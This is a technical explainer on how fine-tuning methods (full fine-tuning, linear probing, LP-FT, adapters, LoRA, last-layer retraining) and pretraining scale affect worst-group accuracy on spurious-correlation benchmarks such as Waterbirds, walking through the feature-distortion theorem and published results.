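# Fine-tuning method, pretraining scale and worst-group accuracy

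## Groups, shortcuts and the ways to adapt a pretrained model

A pretrained model is a neural network whose weights come from an earlier round of training on a large, general dataset, such as a million labelled photographs or the text of English Wikipedia. Most people who build an image or text classifier now start from a pretrained model, give it a new output layer for their own labels, and train it again on their own, usually much smaller, dataset. People often call this second round fine-tuning, though it doesn't always update the whole network.

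The smaller dataset tends to contain accidental correlations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) mention pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease. Such a classifier can do very well on X-rays from the same hospitals and still misclassify patients whose diagnosis differs from the one the token usually indicates. How badly it fails depends on the data, and perhaps also on the adaptation method and the amount of pretraining. To measure these effects, researchers need a dataset in which they know the accidental correlation.

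### Waterbirds, worked through

The usual choice is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water or forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

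The bird is the *core feature*, which defines the label. The background is the *spurious attribute*, or shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the correlation breaks. A *group* is all the examples with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
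|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The *minority groups* are those in which the shortcut points to the wrong label: landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. (The order of these counts matters, and Kirichenko and colleagues attach them to the wrong groups in their text, starting with 3,498 waterbirds on water. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tabulate them as above, with landbirds outnumbering waterbirds 3.31 to 1, and Sagawa and colleagues also give waterbirds on land as the group of 56.)

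Now take a classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. It gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, and it gets all of the other 240 wrong. *Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) is the lowest test accuracy over all groups,

$$\mathrm{WGA} = \min_{g}\ \mathrm{Acc}(g),$$

and for this classifier it is 0%. The *robustness gap*, average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, is 95.0 points. A classifier that recognised every bird would have no gap at all, yet it would beat the background rule by only five points on average. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which of the two one has.

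The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because otherwise the minority groups would be too small to measure. The background rule would therefore score 50% on the raw test images. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the rule's score back to 95.0%. LaBonte and colleagues do the same. A robustness gap computed from the raw average would not be comparable with theirs.

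Real networks fall between the two extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, starting from pretrained weights. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, a gap of 37.3 points. It classified every training image correctly, including the few from minority groups, but had not learned a rule for those groups that carried over to new images.

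### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Three other datasets turn up alongside Waterbirds in this literature.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, labeled by whether their hair is blond. The shortcut is gender, and non-blond faces outnumber blond ones 5.71 to 1. The shortcut works mainly for men, since 98% of them are not blond, while 76% of the women are not blond either. It therefore causes problems mainly for blond men, who make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

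Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The three classes are about equally frequent. The shortcut is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, since 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions.

CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of a gender, race, religion or LGBT identity. LaBonte and colleagues report 7.85 non-toxic comments for each toxic one, though the counts in their table give 7.82. The shortcut is much more weakly correlated with the label than in Waterbirds. About 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

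CivilComments also exists in two versions. One combines all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and has four groups, while the other keeps the identities separate. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy because it is measured on few images. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men. Sagawa and colleagues estimated that the size of the test group alone gives a standard deviation of 3.7 points for one CelebA result and 1.9 points for the matching Waterbirds result. A lead of two or three points on CelebA from a single run is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

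### Training for the average and training for the worst group

The 60.0% on Waterbirds came from *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which is ordinary training. With model weights $\theta$ and a loss $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, ERM lowers the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

In Waterbirds, 95% of the terms in that sum come from images where the background gives the right answer. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average over examples with the maximum over groups:

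$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each example's update by the weight of its group. This requires a group label on every training example. Such labels often do not exist, so group DRO is perhaps most useful as a yardstick for what is possible when they do.

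Group DRO also needs regularization to keep the network from fitting the training set perfectly. Once every example has almost no loss, the average loss that ERM minimizes and the worst-group loss that group DRO minimizes are both close to zero and hardly differ. Sagawa and colleagues found that, in this situation, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group in CelebA. With a tuned weight penalty and early stopping, group DRO's worst-group accuracy reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. ERM, with the same kind of tuning, reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%.

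On Waterbirds, training settings alone changed the worst-group accuracy of an ERM-trained ResNet-50 by more than 50 points. It was 60.0% after 300 passes over the data, 21.3% with a strong weight penalty and 6.7% after a single pass, while average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 97.3%. This is a good reason to distrust any comparison of adaptation methods that doesn't control those settings.

*Class balancing* gives the classes, rather than the groups, equal frequency or equal weight in training. This can be done by discarding examples from the larger class, sampling the smaller class more often, or increasing the weight of the smaller class in the loss. None of these methods needs group labels, but equalizing the numbers of landbirds and waterbirds does not by itself increase the share of landbirds shown on water.

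### What each method trains and what it freezes

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write a model as

$$f(x) = v^\top g_B(x).$$

The feature extractor $g_B$ is the whole network except its last layer, with weights $B$. It outputs a list of numbers called features. The head $v$ is the last linear layer, which turns the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies initial weights $B_0$ for the extractor but usually no head for the new task.

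In *full fine-tuning*, gradient descent starts from $B_0$ and a random or zero head and updates both together. The features therefore begin to change while the head is still mostly untrained. Kumar and colleagues' theorem on *feature distortion* relies on this coupling. Feature distortion is a change of the features along directions present in the fine-tuning data while other directions stay the same.

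*Linear probing* holds $B$ at $B_0$ and trains only $v$. For classification, this is typically logistic regression on fixed features. *LP-FT* first fits a head by linear probing, then unfreezes the network and runs full fine-tuning from that head. Since the head is already roughly right when fine-tuning begins, the features should change less. The probing stage takes little compute, so LP-FT needs about as much as full fine-tuning.

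The remaining methods are forms of *parameter-efficient tuning*. *Adapters* (2023), a paper about a software library for these methods, defines them as training a small set of weights, either new or selected from the pretrained ones, while the rest stay frozen. Read literally, this definition includes linear probing. Unlike linear probing, adapters, prompt tuning and LoRA act before the last layer, so they change the features that reach the head.

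Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, insert two small modules, called *adapters*, into every layer of a Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. An adapter takes the $d$ numbers output by part of the layer, projects them down to a much smaller number $m$, applies a nonlinear function, projects back up to $d$, and adds the result to its input. Each adapter adds $2md + d + m$ weights. The projections start near zero, so the adapter initially leaves its input almost unchanged and the network behaves as it did after pretraining. Training updates the adapters, the layer-normalization parameters (which rescale activations) and the head, while all other weights stay frozen. On GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, this method scored 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many weights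 per task. These ordinary test scores do not measure performance on minority groups.

*Prompt tuning* freezes the network and trains part of its input. It adds a few trainable vectors to the embedded text, runs both through the network, and uses the error to adjust the vectors. Prefix tuning is closely related and does this with a block at the front of the sequence. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found in *LoRA* that prefix tuning was hard to optimise and that its performance did not rise steadily as they added trainable weights. The trainable block also takes up room in the sequence that the text could have used.

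Their own method, *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), works on the weight matrices themselves. It freezes a pretrained matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and adds a product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}.$$

(This $B$ is unrelated to the feature extractor's weights above.) The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the update. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, plus a head where the task needs one. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so their product is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Adding the update to $W_0$ after training lets the network run at its original speed. Notation varies between papers, and He, Ye and colleagues (2026) swap $A$ and $B$ in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*.

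For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million parameters. LoRA with rank 8 trains $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$, about 0.4% as many.

That 0.4% does not measure how much LoRA changes the model, because low rank limits the shape of the update but not its size. The entries of $A$ and $B$ can grow, $\alpha$ multiplies them, and He and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than to its other settings. According to Hu and colleagues, LoRA on every weight matrix with a high enough rank (and trained biases) comes close to full fine-tuning in what it can express. Finding out whether a given LoRA run moves the features less than a given full fine-tuning run therefore requires measurement.

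*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), is easy to confuse with linear probing because it also freezes the features and fits a linear head. But it starts from a model already trained on the task, including its shortcut. It replaces that model's head with one fitted on a small, group-balanced set, in which the background no longer predicts the bird.

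The data used to train a linear head greatly affects what can be concluded from its accuracy. A linear probe trained on the ordinary Waterbirds training set can lower its loss by using the background, which matches the bird type 95% of the time. If the probe does badly on waterbirds on land, the features may still contain everything needed to recognise the bird. Last-layer retraining uses data in which the background shortcut fails, so the head gains nothing from the background and its worst-group accuracy is better evidence of what information the features contain. The ordinary methods do not get this data, so comparing them with last-layer retraining is not like for like.

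### Two kinds of pretraining scale

"Larger pretraining" can mean a larger model or more data. LaBonte and colleagues vary model size. Their ConvNeXt-V2 image networks range from 3.4 million to 87.7 million weights, all pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs, and their BERT text models range from 4.4 million to 109 million weights, all pretrained on the same books and Wikipedia text. The complementary experiment is to keep the architecture fixed and pretrain it on more examples.

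Many comparisons of pretrained models change several factors at once. For example, a small ImageNet network and a large CLIP model, which learns from images paired with text, differ in network size, amount of data, kind of data and training objective. If the CLIP model has higher worst-group accuracy, any of these four differences could be responsible.

The distinction between network size and pretraining data matters because the usual reason for expecting scale to help is mostly about data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that features can be good for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs if pretraining covered both. Training a bigger network on the same photographs doesn't widen that coverage, though the network might still learn more from them.

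### The claim and its rival

A common argument holds that full fine-tuning of large pretrained models brings shortcuts back by distorting good features. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Larger pretraining gives features from which one can read the core feature, so that some linear head could tell the birds apart on any background.
2. Full fine-tuning changes those features.
3. The change makes the model rely on the shortcut.
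4. Methods that change the features less therefore keep more of the benefit of scale.

This argument is coherent, but some parts are better supported than others. Kumar and colleagues assume good pretrained features and prove, for a simplified two-layer linear network, that full fine-tuning can distort them. Their ten experimental datasets involve shifts such as training on sketches and testing on photographs, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe, and include none of the four group benchmarks. A landbird on water is a different kind of test, because the training set has thousands of landbirds and over a thousand water backgrounds but few images that combine the two. Even if fine-tuning changes the features, it takes separate evidence to show that the model now uses the background.

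The inference about gentler methods has a similar gap, because a model can retain more of its pretrained knowledge and still rely on a shortcut. He et al. cite several studies in which LoRA stays closer to pretrained knowledge and forgets less of it than full fine-tuning does, which fits the idea that LoRA changes less. But even linear probing, which changes no features, trains a head that can learn to use the background if the pretrained features encode it.

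Kirichenko and colleagues offer the rival explanation that the core feature survives training and the problem is in the head. The features encode both the bird and the background, but the head gives the background too much weight because it was fitted to data where the background nearly always predicts the label correctly. On this account, full fine-tuning can produce a model with very low worst-group accuracy even though its features are adequate.

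The remedy is gentler tuning if fine-tuning has damaged the core feature, or retraining the head on a small balanced dataset if only the head is at fault. To test which explanation holds, a fresh head can be fitted on group-balanced data, once to the pretrained features and once to the features after full fine-tuning. The fine-tuned features should do worse if the core feature was damaged. If only the head was at fault, they should do about as well or better, since they have been trained on the task. Both explanations may also be partly right, with fine-tuning slightly degrading the core feature and the head then underweighting what remains.

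## Full fine-tuning, linear probing and feature distortion

The idea that full fine-tuning distorts good features comes mainly from a theorem and experiments by Kumar and colleagues. How far their results apply to minority groups depends on the details of the experiments and the proof.

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues adapted each pretrained network by full fine-tuning, by linear probing and by LP-FT. They measured in-distribution (ID) accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training images, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on images with the same labels but a different origin. In Living-17, for example, where the task is to name one of 17 kinds of animal, the training bears are black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD bears are brown bears and polar bears.

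Most of the networks were ResNet-50s. For the CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30 tasks, the network was pretrained with MoCo-v2 on ImageNet photographs without their labels. The DomainNet experiments used a CLIP ResNet-50, the ImageNet experiments used a larger CLIP vision transformer (ViT-B/16), and the experiments on FMoW, the satellite task, used a network pretrained on satellite images. The researchers picked learning rates, stopping points and weight penalties by ID accuracy alone.

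| OOD test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Entity-30 | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Living-17 | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| DomainNet | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| FMoW | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| Average of all ten tests | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

The other four tests evaluate models trained on ImageNet. Linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 18.2 points on ImageNet-R, 17.9 on ImageNet-A and 5.9 on ImageNet-Sketch, but lost by 1.8 on ImageNetV2. Full fine-tuning did better in-distribution, averaging 85.1% against 82.9% for linear probing. LP-FT averaged 85.7% in-distribution, about half a point above full fine-tuning, and beat full fine-tuning by almost ten points out-of-distribution.

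DomainNet's 24-point gap makes up over a third of the total, and without it the average OOD lead of linear probing falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. DomainNet is also the only task where full fine-tuning did worse in-distribution (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because the training set is fairly small, at around 20,000 images. It is therefore not a clear example of full fine-tuning trading OOD accuracy for ID accuracy.

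Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing when the distribution shift was small or the pretrained features were weak. The shift was small for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which are attempts to collect the original test sets again. With weaker features, from a MoCo-v1 checkpoint that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning reached 71% OOD accuracy on Living-17 and linear probing reached 66%.

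Some of the individual results also depend on the training recipe. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) ran the three methods on CIFAR-10, DomainNet and Living-17 with the same kinds of pretrained network. On DomainNet and Living-17, they found the same ranking of full fine-tuning and linear probing, with larger gaps. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on both OOD tests, by 7.7 and 3.5 points, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found it 2.7 points behind on STL.

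Kumar and colleagues expect the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning to grow as pretrained features improve. The step from MoCo-v1 to MoCo-v2 fits this, but their CLIP results on Living-17 don't. With the ResNet-50, linear probing reached 78.6% and full fine-tuning 67.3%. With the larger ViT-B/16, pretrained on the same image-text data, both methods did better and the gap shrank, with linear probing at 87.6% and full fine-tuning at 81.5%. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because it comes from one dataset and the architecture changes along with the size.

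### The derivation in a two-layer linear network

For the proof, Kumar and colleagues replace the deep network with a linear one, $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and their targets in $Y$, the squared loss is

$$L(v, B) = \lVert X B^\top v - Y \rVert^2,$$

and its gradient for the feature extractor is

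$$\nabla_B L = 2\, v\, (X B^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, so that $Xu = 0$, then $(\nabla_B L)\,u = 0$. Gradient descent therefore never changes $Bu$, the features for that direction. It does change the features for directions that occur in the training data, and the same head multiplies both sets of features.

A case with two inputs and one feature shows the damage. Let the true weights be $(1, 1)$, so the correct output is the sum of the two inputs. All training data lie on the first axis, and a single example with input $(1, 0)$ and target 1 is enough. Pretraining gives the feature weights $(b_1, b_2) = (0.707, 0.707)$, which point in the same direction as the true weights. The head is a single number $v$, and the model's overall weights are $(v b_1, v b_2)$.

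Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and solves $0.707\,v = 1$, which gives $v = 1.414$ and overall weights of $(1, 1)$. The weight on the second axis is correct even though the training data don't cover that axis, because the pretrained feature weights both axes equally.

Full fine-tuning from a zero head changes $v$ and $b_1$ together, at the rates

$$\dot v = 2(1 - v b_1)\, b_1, \qquad \dot b_1 = 2(1 - v b_1)\, v, \qquad \dot b_2 = 0.$$

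Multiplying the rate for $v$ by $v$ and the rate for $b_1$ by $b_1$ gives the same result, so $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant. It starts at $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. Training ends when $v b_1 = 1$, and substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ gives

$$v^2 - \frac{1}{v^2} = -\frac{1}{2},$$

so $v^2 = 0.781$, $v = 0.884$ and $b_1 = 1.132$. The overall weights are $(1,\ 0.884 \times 0.707) = (1, 0.62)$. The model fits the training data perfectly and answers 0.62 instead of 1 on the test input $(0, 1)$.

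Early stopping doesn't help here, because the second weight is $0.707\,v$ and $v$ rises from 0 to only 0.884, short of the 1.414 it would need. The error can also go the other way. With an initial head of 3 instead of 0, the same calculation gives final weights of $(1, 2.08)$, which is too much weight on the unseen axis.

LP-FT starts from the probed head, $v = 1.414$. The training error is already zero, so both gradients are zero and the model stays at $(1, 1)$.

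In the general theorem, $S^\perp$ is the set of directions missing from the training data, $R_0$ is the space that the pretrained features read from, $v_0$ is the initial head, and $v_\star$ and $w_\star$ are the ideal head and the ideal overall weights. At every moment of full fine-tuning,

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right),$$

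where $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how badly the initial head is off and $\epsilon$ measures the error in the pretrained features. The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest amount by which the test inputs vary in any direction, and the cosine is above zero when the missing directions reach every pretrained feature. In the two-input case, with test inputs that vary equally along both axes, the bound comes to 0.24. The actual root error is 0.38.

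The guarantee for LP-FT is much narrower. Kumar and colleagues prove that it has zero OOD error when the pretrained features are perfect, but linear probing alone also has zero error in that case. They give no upper bound on LP-FT's error for imperfect features, so the case for using it on real networks is empirical.

### Measured feature changes

Kumar and colleagues also measured how far each image's features moved during training. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved them by an average distance of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images, while LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. On three of the five training sets, LP-FT moved the ID features less than full fine-tuning did by a factor of about 9 (FMoW), 17 (Living-17) and 1,000 (DomainNet).

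ID features moved further than OOD features in nine of ten comparisons, as the theory predicts. But in the linear model, features don't move at all in directions missing from the training data, whereas on Living-17 the OOD features moved 89% as far as the ID ones. Real networks use most of the same weights for ID and OOD images, so the proof's separation between the two is at best a rough approximation.

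The comparison with LP-FT has a different weakness. LP-FT usually runs at a lower learning rate, and the smaller steps may account for part of the small movement. Trivedi and colleagues needed rates as low as 0.0000003, along with frozen batch-normalization parameters (which rescale activations inside the network), to get acceptable results from it.

Other ways of limiting how much the pretrained features change give better support for the mechanism. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues gave the head a learning rate ten times higher than the rest of the network, so that it could converge before the features changed much. This raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% with full fine-tuning to 80.4%. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights gave 80.0%, and freezing the pretrained network and training a second one beside it gave 81.0%. All three methods fell short of linear probing (82.2%) and LP-FT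 (82.6%), but they improved on full fine-tuning, as the mechanism predicts.

### Whether the theorem covers minority groups

The theorem is about directions absent from the training data, but the minority groups in Waterbirds are present, though rare. A small extension of the linear model, which Kumar and colleagues do not work through, shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose two numbers describe each image, one for the bird and one for the background, and each is $+1$ (water) or $-1$ (land). The label is the bird's number, so the true weights are $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that pretraining has produced a single ideal feature, also $(1, 0)$, which ignores the background.

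If bird and background always match in training, every training input is $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The minority groups lie along $(1, -1)$, a direction missing from the training data. Linear probing finds the correct weights, $(1, 0)$. Full fine-tuning from a zero head can move the feature only along $(1, 1)$, and the conserved quantity implies final weights of about $(0.85, 0.15)$. Fine-tuning has mixed the background into a feature that previously ignored it. This is a small example of the claim about shortcuts, although the model still classifies the minority groups correctly, with a score of 0.71 instead of 1.

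If 5% of the training images break the match between bird and background, as in Waterbirds, the training set includes the inputs $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and no direction is missing. Only the weights $(1, 0)$ fit all the data, and full fine-tuning reaches them if it runs long enough. This may be slow because only those 5% of images push weight off the background, but the theorem no longer gives reason to expect lasting damage.

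Real images have far more dimensions than two, but this cannot explain why accuracy drops on the minority groups in particular. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds can span only a small part of that space. Every new image therefore lies partly outside the span of the training data, whether it shows a landbird on land (a majority group) or a landbird on water (a minority group).

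The experiments leave the same gap. Of the ten tests, Living-17 comes closest to a group benchmark, since *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy on it, for example 53.3% (with 90.8% on average) for ordinary training on top of a frozen CLIP ResNet-50. But that comparison freezes the pretrained network throughout, so it doesn't test full fine-tuning. Living-17 also tests networks on new kinds of object, such as polar bears after training on black bears and sloth bears, rather than on rare pairings of familiar things. The work of Kumar and colleagues therefore gives good reason to suspect that full fine-tuning strengthens shortcuts, but doesn't demonstrate it.

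### Simplicity bias and the probing stage

Linear probing was easy in the example above because the feature was ideal, but real pretrained features also encode the background. If the probe is given both numbers as separate features and trained from zero on data where they always match, it ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. This solution fits the training data perfectly but outputs a score of exactly 0 on both minority groups. If LP-FT starts there, the training error and gradients are zero, so fine-tuning leaves the wrong solution unchanged, just as it preserved the correct answer $(1, 1)$ earlier.

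This is the main objection to LP-FT under shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues explain it in terms of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones would predict better. They argue that if the probe reaches a low loss by using a simple feature, fine-tuning may produce no gradient towards the complex ones. Limiting feature distortion is then not enough, and the probing stage needs attention as well.

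A linear probe might seem too plain to have such a bias. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show where it comes from. The usual probe is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which is also what Kumar and colleagues used on most of their datasets. Write the probe in terms of directions in feature space, each rescaled to have variance 1, and let $c_j$ be its weight on direction $j$. The penalty becomes

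$$\tau \sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the original variance along that direction and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Directions in which the features vary a lot are cheap to use. Directions in which they vary little are expensive.

In the bird-and-background example with a 95% match, the direction where the two agree has variance 1.9 and the direction where they differ has variance 0.1. Telling bird from background requires the second direction, where a penalty on the weights is 19 times as large relative to the variance. Without a penalty, a least-squares probe finds the weights $(1, 0)$. With a penalty of $\tau = 0.1$, it finds $(0.725, 0.225)$, and its score on the minority groups falls from 1 to 0.5. In a real network, noise from hundreds of other features will often be enough to make a probe with that margin misclassify minority examples.

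As a remedy, Holstege and colleagues propose *whitening* the features, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance 1, before fitting the probe. This needs no group labels. They tested it on synthetic data with a core feature, a spurious feature on five times the scale that matched the label 90% of the time, and a varying number of noise features. Ordinary logistic regression used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions with noise. After whitening, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. For the case with more noise features than examples, their theorem gives limiting weights of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious one at these settings. However, the core and spurious features are equally noisy in this setup, which makes the core feature the better predictor. Whitening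 helps less when the spurious feature is more reliable than the core feature.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the adaptation methods on images they call dominoes. Each one joins a CIFAR-10 picture, which determines the label, to a handwritten MNIST digit, which is the easier feature to learn. In training, the digit matched the picture's class 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. The test used pictures from STL instead of CIFAR-10 and paired them with digits at random, so a model that relied only on the digit would get about 10% accuracy. All methods except training from scratch started from the MoCo-v2 ResNet-50.

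| Digit matches class in training | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 84.2% | 18.2% |
| 99% | 78.6% | 36.3% | 78.1% | 12.0% |
| 100% | 77.0% | 27.0% | 75.5% | 10.6% |

The large effect here is the collapse in accuracy under full fine-tuning. It is also the best evidence so far for the claim about shortcuts, because all three adaptation methods used the same pretrained network, data and test, and only full fine-tuning collapsed. Full fine-tuning had learned to read the digits, so it had the highest accuracy of all, 98% to 99%, on test images where the digit still matched the class.

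The evidence for the objection to LP-FT is much weaker. LP-FT falls behind linear probing at 99% and 100%, but only by 0.5 and 1.5 points, averaged over three runs. Trivedi and colleagues take its lead at 95% as a sign that moderate distortion helps against simplicity bias. But LP-FT gained more on images where the digit matched (6.4 points, against 5.1 with random digits), so it may have become better at recognising STL pictures while relying on the digit about as much as before.

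A handwritten digit may also be an unusual shortcut. ImageNet contains few of them, so its frozen features perhaps encode digits poorly, which would limit how much a linear probe could use them. Full fine-tuning can learn new features that detect digits. If that is what happened, it learned a new shortcut without needing to distort existing features. Water and forest, in contrast, are common in ImageNet, so a probe on Waterbirds can use them from the start.

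Trivedi and colleagues make the probing stage harder to stop the probe from relying on the easy feature. They do this in one of three ways: perturbing the features in the direction that most changes the prediction, perturbing them in the direction that makes the probe least certain, or training several sparse probes and averaging their weights. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting head. On the dominoes, these variants beat plain LP-FT by at least 2 points and full fine-tuning by at least 20 with random digits. The gains on real data were small. OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86.8% to between 88.5% and 89.0%, while on Living-17 and DomainNet it barely changed and sometimes fell. None of these three datasets has labelled shortcuts.

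### The size of the head in language models

The experiments so far all use images. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, studied LP-FT in RoBERTa-base, a BERT-like text model, on 13 classification datasets. It outperformed full fine-tuning both ID and OOD. They attribute its small feature changes partly to the size of the probed head, which Kumar and colleagues had left out.

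Their tool is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network by its first-order response to small changes in its weights. If $V_0$ is the head at the start of fine-tuning, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\delta_i$ the gap between the correct label and the predicted probabilities on training example $i$, the features $\phi(x)$ change by

$$\Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta^{\phi}(x, x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i,$$

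where $\Theta^\phi$ measures how strongly a training step on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$. The outputs are the head times the features, so the part of their change that comes from the features contains $V_0$ twice. Doubling the head doubles the change in features and quadruples the resulting change in outputs. Features therefore need to move only half as far for the same effect on the predictions.

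Linear probing greatly increases the norm of the head, because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct outputs grow, and in a probe only the head can change to make them grow. On RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, probing raised the norm from 0.78 to 31, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. To test whether the norm itself matters, Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before the fine-tuning stage. Larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes, including in ordinary fine-tuning.

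A large head makes the model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing all outputs by a constant fitted on validation data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. This correction never changes which class the model predicts, so it doesn't affect worst-group accuracy.

Tomihari and Sato point out that their analysis covers a single pass of training under an approximation that may miss much of the real dynamics. They also don't report group accuracies. But if their formula holds, LP-FT could undo part of a probe's reliance on the background, provided that the training set contains some minority images, because the push on the features is proportional to the error $\delta_i$. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning, the head is random and the errors are large everywhere, so in Waterbirds about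 95% of the push comes from images where the background predicts the label correctly. After a probe that relies on the background, the errors on those images are small, and most of the remaining push comes from the minority groups.

### LP-FT on Waterbirds

Few papers report LP-FT results on the group benchmarks, and results for CelebA are even harder to find than those for Waterbirds. The most direct comparison is in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which uses a CLIP model with a ConvNeXt image network and two versions of Waterbirds. In the standard version, 95% of training birds are on their usual background. In the other, all of them are, so the minority groups have no training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy over five runs. WiSE-FT, the third method, averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the original.

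| Method | 95% match | 100% match |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 57.1% | 31.3% |
| LP-FT | 73.9% | 18.7% |
| WiSE-FT | 65.8% | 21.6% |

Changing the features raised worst-group accuracy by 16.8 points over leaving them frozen when the training set had a few minority images, but lowered it by 12.6 points when it had none. The standard deviations are between 0.5 and 1.4 points, so neither difference is noise. On the dominoes, LP-FT was likewise ahead of linear probing at 95% and slightly behind at 100%. This pattern is what one would expect if the remaining errors on minority images cause the correction.

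The results in the 95% column don't fit well with the view that methods that change the features less keep more robustness, since linear probing doesn't change the features at all and comes last. The 100% column fits better, and it is also the setting where a direction is actually missing from the training data, as the theorem requires. But even there, linear probing classifies less than a third of the worst group correctly, so preserving the features was far from enough to make the model robust.

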